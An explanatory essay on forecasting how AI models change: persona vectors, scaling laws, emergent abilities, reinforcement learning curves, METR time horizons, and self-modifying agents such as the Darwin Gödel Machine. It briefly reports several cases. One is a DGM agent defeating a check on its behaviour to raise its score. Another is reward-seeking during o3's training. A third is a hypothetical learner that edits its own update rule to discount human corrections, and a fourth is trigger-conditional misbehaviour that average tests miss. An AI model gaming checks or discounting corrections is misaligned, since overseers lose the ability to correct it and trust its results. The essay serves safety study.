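In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, proposed a method for predicting how a set of training examples will change a model before the model is trained on them. The method uses what they called persona vectors. To find the vector for a trait such as malice, they prompt a model to answer questions with the trait and then without it, and average the network's internal values in each case. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of internal values, and movement along it corresponds to more of the trait.

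Researchers can judge a training set by comparing each training answer with the model's own answer to the same prompt. If the training answers average 3.1 along the malice vector and the model's own answers average 1.1, the difference is 2.0, and fine-tuning will probably make the model more malicious. If the difference is close to zero, the data resemble what the model already does, so the trait will probably change little.

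Chen and colleagues tested this for malice, flattery and making up facts, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The distance a model moved along a vector during fine-tuning correlated with the strength of the trait afterwards, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. The measure taken from the data alone, before training, also predicted the trait well. In a large collection of real conversations, it identified examples that strengthened a trait even after a language model had screened the collection for that trait. It could also detect some unexpected effects, such as an increase in malice after training on wrong answers to mathematics problems.

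These are among the best forecasts of this kind so far, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers had built many of the training sets to produce the traits in varying strengths, and that range makes a high correlation easier to reach. They also measured each trait as an average over a set of questions, which would not reveal a model that misbehaves only when a trigger phrase or a visible grader is present. Someone also has to name the trait before the method can be used to look for it. Betley and colleagues might have used it to foresee the effect of their insecure code, but only if they had already suspected that code could make a model malicious.

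## 2020–2026: forecasting the performance of larger models

Persona vectors help to forecast how further training will change an existing model. To forecast how a larger model will perform before training it, companies extrapolate from smaller ones. Since 2020 this has worked very well for the loss, but much less well for abilities, which matter more to the companies and their customers.

### Scaling laws

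A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. When data were plentiful, the loss fell with the number of parameters N as

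L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Under this formula, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the size of the model. The formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computation, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. The loss was higher on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, but by a roughly constant amount, so it fell as the loss on the training text fell.

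Researchers also used the laws to decide how to divide computation between model size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on less data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with ten times the computation should make their model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

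Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, developers should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which engineers lower gradually during training. By their account, Kaplan and colleagues had taken the losses for smaller amounts of data from partway through longer runs, without shortening the schedule to match. Those losses are higher than they would be at the end of a shorter schedule, so training on less data looked worse than it is. Partly because of this mismatch, Kaplan and colleagues' law, though very regular, had led developers to train models that were too large for the computation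 available.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text is never fully predictable. The other terms are the loss added by having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of data. To test the balance of parameters and data derived from the formula, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

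| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

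The formula itself needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, then fitted the same kind of formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's group later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding the exponents also made the published fit worse. Besiroglu and colleagues had become suspicious partly because margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

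For Chinchilla, the refit predicts a loss of about 1.97, close to the original formula's 1.94, but the two differ more when extrapolated. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the original predicts 1.80 and the refit 1.88. According to the refit, no model of this kind could reach 1.80, however large. The refit does support the practical advice. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, while the original formula implied about 70. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

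### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before it knew the results, both based on models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4. One was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is computation, to the smaller models' losses. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

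The other forecast was of programming ability, measured by HumanEval, a set of problems with automatic tests. A model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of computation. Suppose a model with a ten-thousandth of the final computation solves a problem on 5% of attempts, and a model with a thousandth solves it on 12%. Then −ln(pass rate) has fallen from 3.0 to 2.1, a factor of 0.7. If it falls by the same factor each time, three more tenfold increases in computation bring it to 0.72, a pass rate of about 49%, which someone who looked only at the first two pass rates might not have expected.

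OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. It published the results for one group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for four others were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This is strong evidence that some abilities can be forecast across a thousandfold increase in computation. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted its curve only to problems that every small model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts, so the forecasts covered abilities that small models already had to some degree. OpenAI reported no such forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in around the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in around the top tenth. It also described a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had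 done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret.

### Emergent abilities

The loss measures how well a model predicts text on average. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on adding three-digit numbers, so a model's loss can fall a lot before the model learns to add. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

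On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Similarly, asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only once models reached about 100 billion parameters.

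The Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how such cases can mislead experts. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training was at fault, and suggested a different kind of model. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters. Better data or training can lower the size at which an ability appears, so Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always needs a particular size.

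### Scoring that creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

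| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The middle column improves steadily, but the last one stays near zero and then shoots up. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero about nine times out of ten. (Mistakes in real answers aren't independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the formula still matched the general pattern.)

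Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of correct answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full marks if the right option had the highest probability and none otherwise. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared under a score that took account of the probabilities. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough score.

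Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved among small models while the scores stayed flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it didn't predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

The reply shows convincingly that a jump in the score needn't mean a jump inside the model. But strict scoring is often appropriate, because a program with one wrong token may not run at all. Forecasting a strict score requires a very accurate forecast of the smooth quantity behind it. If someone expects a per-token accuracy of 0.90 and gets 0.95, the five-point error becomes a 25-point error in the strict score for a ten-token answer. For longer answers the error can be larger.

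### Why task scores remain hard to forecast

Even a perfect forecast of the probability that a model gives to the right answers is not enough to predict its score on a multiple-choice test. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. If the three wrong options have 25%, 25% and 20%, the model answers correctly. If they have 35%, 20% and 15%, it answers wrongly, although the loss on the right answer is the same. So a forecaster also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change as models grow.

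Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, to check how often task scores follow a simple curve. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

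They also found that seemingly small choices could change the result. When they measured loss on a web-text collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve faster at answering questions about conversations than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. On a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one laboratory's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers check whether a task scales predictably in their own set-up before relying on a forecast. Their data came from only two projects, and they expect that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable, so the 39% figure may change.

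*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or the way they divide text into tokens. A developer can therefore use a cheap model to learn about a more expensive one with the same loss. This helps less when the larger model will reach a lower loss than any earlier model, because the developer still has to extrapolate from loss to ability. The overview also finds that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity in task scores.

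Chance can also produce jumps in performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small networks trained many times on addition, with different random seeds, and then tested on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. Depending on the seeds, the same experiment can therefore show a smooth curve or a sharp jump. For example, if successful runs score 90% and unsuccessful ones 10%, and a larger network raises the share of successful runs from one in ten to six in ten, the average score rises from 18% to 58%. But someone who trains only one network of each size will see scores near 10% or 90%, and may conclude that an ability has suddenly emerged.

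Researchers have found training runs that split into two groups with different outcomes, but mainly in small networks on artificial tasks, so it isn't clear how common this is in large language models. If large models behave the same way, the best forecast for a company that can afford only one run of its largest model would be a probability for each outcome, since the average would describe neither. Some changes in small models also seem to be abrupt in themselves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which strict scoring can't explain.

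### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Pretraining laws do not cover reinforcement learning, which since 2024 has become an important source of new abilities. In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published fitted curves for it, based on more than 400,000 hours of work by graphics chips. They described the share of problems solved, R, as an S-shaped function of computation:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

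R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Early results are a poor guide to later performance because methods can have different ceilings. Suppose two training methods start at 20%, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point after 2,000 chip-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 10,000. After 2,000 chip-hours the first method leads by 35% to 27%, but after 100,000 it trails by 49% to 56%.

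In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and accurately predicted the score at 100,000. They extrapolated by a factor of two, compared with at least 1,000 for GPT-4. The test problems were also of the same kind as the training problems, so the forecast was of average performance on familiar data.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked for regularity in the weights themselves. A network stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices, and subtracting the matrix before training from the one after it gives the change, ΔW. Any such change is a sum of simple patterns:

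ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, every entry is the product of one number for its row, one for its column and an overall strength σ. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but about 2,000 numbers specify one pattern. The researchers kept only the strongest pattern in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. Across 13 models and 10 training methods, the resulting models averaged about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

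This percentage makes the result look a little stronger than it is, because the model already had some of that accuracy before training. If a model improves from 40% to 50% and the reconstructed version scores 49%, the reconstructed version has 98% of the final accuracy but only 90% of the gain. In one comparison, the strongest pattern made up only about 19% of the change in the weights by size, so training also moves the weights in many other directions, which add little to the score. Controls suggest that the finding is specific to reinforcement learning. When Cai and colleagues repeated the test on a model fine-tuned on worked solutions, the strongest pattern gave only 2.5% of the trained model's accuracy on a mathematics test.

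The pattern also changed along a nearly straight line during training, so the researchers could estimate the final pattern from an early part of the run and add it to the model without finishing the training. They tried this on an 8-billion-parameter model with three reinforcement learning methods, stopping after 40% of the training. The scores are averages over six tests, mostly of mathematics.

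| Method | Score after 40% of training | Score after extrapolation | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

Extrapolation closed almost all of the remaining gap for models trained with DAPO, about two thirds with GRPO and about half with RLOO. It also worked for a model that learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself. In that case, the model extrapolated from 60% of the run scored 81% on a mathematics test, while the fully trained model scored 77%, so the extrapolation was a useful shortcut but not an accurate forecast of the finished model.

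Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the changes are so regular. Their method also needs data from the early part of the actual run, so a company can't use it to predict results before training begins. They tried to reproduce high scores and did not test for side effects such as the reward-seeking that grew during o3's training, so a model whose mathematics improves predictably may still change in unexpected ways elsewhere.

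### METR's time horizon

A scaling law describes what happens when developers enlarge a model and keep the method much the same. Forecasters also extend trends across models from different companies, whose methods change from year to year. The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate, which one can write as

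success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 86% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% success is 15 minutes. These times measure how difficult a task is for people, and the model may finish much faster or slower.

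In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, or growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, describes an update in which METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The horizon had doubled about every four months among models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months among those released in 2025 alone. The essay summarises this as a doubling time of 3.5 months, or growth by a factor of about ten a year.

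Such a change greatly affects forecasts. A horizon of one hour grows to about 11 hours in two years if it doubles every seven months, but to about 116 hours, or nearly three working weeks, if it doubles every 3.5 months. METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but METR had only six models as evidence. Forecasts based on the old rate were already out of date by the time there was good evidence of the faster one.

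The size of the change is uncertain. Commenters on the essay pointed out that growth in the horizon for 80% success had not sped up in the same way among the newest models, and that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates. The tasks also come mainly from programming, where companies concentrate their efforts. But an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks also showed the pace of progress roughly doubling in early 2024, so the acceleration is probably not just a product of METR's tasks.

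The essay attributes much of the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Companies had been spending little on it, so they could multiply that spending quickly for a while. The essay therefore forecasts a return to the old rate in 2026 or 2027, but also allows that growth might speed up further, for instance if AI systems begin to do a substantial part of AI research. Extrapolating from past horizons can't settle which is more likely, because past horizons don't show what drove the growth.

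## 2023–2026: systems that change their own weights or code

METR's trend concerns systems that developers change between releases. Some newer systems change themselves by altering their weights while in use or rewriting the code around the model. People who tested the first version need a reason to believe that their results still apply to later ones. The best reason would be a proof that every change is an improvement. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that makes a change only if there is such a proof.

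### The Gödel machine

The machine in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) may rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that decides on rewrites. At the start, one part of the program deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. Another part searches for proofs. It begins with axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The search works like this:

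1. The machine generates a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. It does this by running many small proof-writing programs, with more time for the shorter ones.
2. Each line of the proof has to be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so no false step can get in.
3. The machine checks whether the last line is the theorem it needs, which says that making this rewrite now has higher utility than not making it.
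4. If so, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace the whole program. If not, it goes on searching.

The theorem in step 3 has the form

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the present program might find later, so the machine won't accept a small gain now if waiting is worth more. Schmidhuber proves that each accepted rewrite is optimal in this sense if the axioms are consistent. The machine's own proof need not calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one.

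A forecaster could not predict the code of such a machine, but could be sure that no rewrite had lowered its expected utility. The difficulty is finding the proofs. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that it will miss infinitely many. They use a simple measure of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and otherwise 0. To prove that a rewrite is an improvement, the machine must prove that the present program will never output 1. If it could prove this for every program that never outputs 1, anyone could solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be unsolvable, by running a program and searching for the proof at the same time.

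A more practical problem for learned systems is that nobody can write down the axioms. A proof that new weights will make a chatbot more useful needs assumptions about what people will ask it and what they will do with the answers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about a goal in the outside world depend on arbitrarily assumed probabilities for what the agent will observe. Existing self-modifying systems therefore test their changes rather than proving anything about them.

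### Trusting a successor's proofs

Suppose that an agent with good axioms wants to hand over to a successor that will also act only on proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why this is harder than approving a single action. The first agent has to confirm in advance that any judgement the second might make will be correct. For every possible action A, it must prove the statement

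if the successor can prove that A is safe, then A is safe.

This looks harmless if both agents use the same axioms, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) states it as

□(□p → p) → □p

where □p means that p is provable in a system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p itself. Now let p be "A is safe". An agent that could prove the trust statement for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. An agent whose axioms lead only to true conclusions therefore can't prove the trust statement in general.

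According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that a self-modifying agent can prove the consistency of its successor's theory only if that theory is weaker than its own. In a long line of successors, each could then prove less than the one before. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Limiting the agents to short proofs doesn't by itself remove it, since the 2016 paper proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

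One way around the obstacle is to restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests forbidding it to act, so that it only helps the first agent to find proofs. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting part of its code off limits. Another way is to give up certainty, since the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes. The paper also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next. These results concern idealised agents. The obstacle limits only what an agent can prove about itself, so it is no reason to expect a well-tested successor to fail.

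### Learning that lasts

A chatbot that spends longer on a hard question does not learn from doing so. Niu and colleagues distinguish this extra computation, which usually has no effect after the answer is finished, from learning in use, which changes the system's weights, memory or other internal state for some time afterwards. Changing the weights has well-known side effects.

The first is catastrophic forgetting, which psychologists described in neural networks in 1989. Suppose a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned to answer 2 to the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It then trains only on a new case, where the input (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, gradient descent changes only w₁, which rises to 3, and the model now answers 4 to the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both cases, but training on the new case alone cannot change w₂. Mixing old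 examples into the new training prevents this, provided they are still available.

The second side effect is loss of plasticity, meaning that a network gradually loses its ability to learn. In *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no nonlinear steps. Part of the cause is that a unit that replaces negative sums with zero can stop learning. If its sum becomes negative for every input, its output is always zero. The slope of the loss with respect to its weights is then also zero, so gradient descent can't change those weights unless the unit's inputs change. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a few little-used units to new random values.

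Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, treat the loss of plasticity as a safety problem. They describe a learner that receives both a task reward and corrections from people, and edits its own update rule so that the corrections count for less and less. If each edit lowers the weight on corrections by 10%, about half a percent of the original weight remains after fifty edits. The learner could still pass every test of its current behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much a fixed amount of corrective training still changes the system. Their evidence is a small artificial experiment, so it isn't known whether real systems would develop this way.

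In June 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), in which a language model writes the material for its own weight updates. Given a passage of text, the model writes out some of the passage's implications and is then trained on them by gradient descent. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that makes the updated model better at answering questions. Without the passage in view, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 33% of questions about it correctly before the update and 47% after it. Training on the passage alone raised the score by less than one percentage point. But when the researchers made a series of updates for different passages, accuracy on the earlier passages fell, so test results from after the first update were no longer reliable after the eighth.

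Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, describe an agent that guards against such damage by testing each change to itself against an unchanged copy. The agent is a language model with 27 billion parameters. By "day" it does household tasks in a simulated, text-only environment, and by "night" it studies its records and may edit its own weights directly, without gradient descent. On the second of four nights, it found that about a third of its practice steps had produced no action because its reasoning had reached the length limit first. It located a direction in its internal values that separated short replies from overlong ones, and changed one table of weights along that direction. It ran 13 tests against the unchanged copy, followed by a final check on 256 practice tasks that it had not been able to use earlier that night.

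On new tasks, the edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts, compared with 41.6% for the unchanged one, and its share of wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%. This was the only edit it kept in four nights; it withdrew its changes on the others. Three smaller models of the same family kept no edits. Fan and colleagues call the loop recursive self-improvement, and each night does start from the previous night's weights, but a single successful edit can't show whether improvements build on each other.

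### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Rewriting the scaffold is easier to undo than changing weights, and people can read the result. In May 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It improves coding agents whose underlying language model stays frozen. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes the loop in detail:

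1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. It draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. It usually picks one task at random from those the parent failed.
3. A reasoning model reads the record of that failure and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
4. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
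5. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts several dozen more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
6. Working children join the archive and can become parents themselves.

In step 1, an agent that solves a share s of its tasks and already has c children gets a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four children. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets about 0.05, so weak agents still have some chance of being chosen, and their descendants sometimes perform well.

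After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in public software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. The system's changes included better tools for editing files and a way of comparing several attempted solutions. A version without the archive, which always edited the latest working agent, never got above 23.3%. In a separate experiment, one agent raised its score by defeating a check on its behaviour.

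He used the public records of six DGM runs to test whether the rise came from agents learning from their failures, and found no evidence that it did. The system picks the failed task behind each proposal at random, so if the proposal responds to that failure, the child should fix that task more often than the parent's other failures. In 145 suitable edits, the children fixed the chosen task 12 times, and chance alone would have given about 16. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points or more. A typical edit in the main run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 that had worked before.

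He then simulated the runs with edits that were no better than neutral on average but varied as much as the real ones. Selecting good agents from the archive was enough to produce a median best score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real runs. Without the archive, the simulation reached 24%, compared with the real 23%. The rise is therefore what one would expect if edits help or harm mostly by chance and the system keeps the ones that help. The feedback may still have been useful, since an edit that removes a weakness behind many failures would help with all of them equally. In controlled experiments, feedback about a particular failure raised one small model's success at fixing it by 20 percentage points, but fixing it did not reliably improve the agent on new questions.

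Forecasting here resembles forecasting self-play in Go. The records of failure are little help in predicting which tasks the next edit will fix, but the outcome of a whole run is easier to predict. In 90% of He's simulations of the main run, the best score was between 37% and 65%. The simulations used measurements from the runs they reproduced, so they are not true forecasts, but measurements from the first part of a run might make it possible to forecast the rest.

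### Hyperagents

In the DGM, people wrote the step that turns a failure into an instruction for improvement, and the system cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. One part does the task, and the other modifies the whole program, including itself. The DGM could get better at improving itself only because it was tested on coding, the same skill it needed to edit an agent. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not get better at rewriting its own code.

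A hyperagent system did about as well as the DGM on coding exercises and also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing reward functions for robots. The modifying parts developed features that nobody had asked for, including a lasting memory and a way to track performance across versions. Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from paper review and reward design to grading Olympiad-level mathematics solutions, where they were still good at producing improved agents. Nearly all of this benefit came from the modifying part, so the system had learned something general about how to improve agents.

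The language model was frozen, and in the main experiments the system could not change its tests or how it chose parents. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping such a division between fixed and changeable parts on principle, so that no changeable part both proposes a change and judges it.

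Even with fixed tests, a run is harder to forecast when the system can edit its own improvement procedure. In He's simulation, all the edits in a run came from one distribution, which is reasonable when the same procedure produces them all. Once the procedure improves, early edits may be a poor guide to later ones, roughly as METR's older models were a poor guide to the growth rate of the newer ones.

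### Why tests of version one do not cover version fifty

Suppose that the first version of an agent never acts without permission, and that each edit has a 0.99 probability of preserving this property. If the edits are independent, the property has a 0.99⁴⁹, or 61%, chance of surviving the 49 edits that lead to version 50. Its chance of surviving 100 edits is only 37%. If the probability per edit is 0.999, the chance of surviving 100 edits rises to 90%, but confirming the 0.999 figure with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 edits without a failure.

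Assuming independence can overstate the risk. Many edits don't change code that affects a given property, and failures may be concentrated in certain systems. If half of all systems never lose the property and the other half have a 2% chance of losing it with each edit, the average risk is still 1% per edit at the start, but 57% of systems keep the property through 100 edits. Developers can also retest after each edit and undo the bad ones.

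Assuming independence can also be too optimistic, because a system selects edits that pass its tests, and all of them may damage something the tests leave out. Moser and colleagues construct an example with a time limit. The first agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly, so its test score is 0. Each edit makes one more task fast enough to count but makes the agent fail another of the slow ones. After five edits, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the agent can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. Every edit passed the test without cheating. Testing occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

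The test can also go out of date. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that when a robot-learning system called SEAR reused a saved program for judging success, 91% of the later runs the program passed had actually failed.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how to keep the total risk limited over an endless series of edits. The chance of accepting an unsafe edit has to shrink as the series goes on. For example, if it is 1% for the first edit and 1%/n² for the nth, the system has about a 98% chance of never accepting an unsafe edit. But a stricter test also rejects more safe edits. Suppose the test scores each edit and accepts those above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of unsafe edits follow a bell curve, and those of safe edits follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation.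 To accept only one unsafe edit in a million, the threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. This is 3.75 above the average safe score, so the test accepts only about 87 safe edits in a million.

A gate that proves edits safe avoids this trade-off. If the system's behaviour can change by at most L for each unit of change in its weights, and is now a distance m from unsafe behaviour, then any change in the weights smaller than m/L is safe. Scrivens tested such a gate on additions to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and it accepted 35% of the safe edits. In the full-sized test, however, the guarantee depended on an estimate of L. The accepted edits also all stay close to a version already known to be safe, so a large change requires someone to show that a new starting point is safe.

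### Limits on what a system can reach

The guarantees of classical learning theory depend on a fixed set of candidate models, which a self-modifying agent may enlarge. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) showed in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that the guarantees still hold if and only if a single fixed limit applies to the capacity, such as the VC dimension, of every set of models the agent can reach under its own rules for accepting changes. This is true whether the agent edits its architecture or the way it represents data, because only the resulting set of models matters. Without such a limit, an agent that accepts every change that improves its immediate score may end up with a set so rich that a good fit to the training data is no longer evidence of how well a model will do on new cases.

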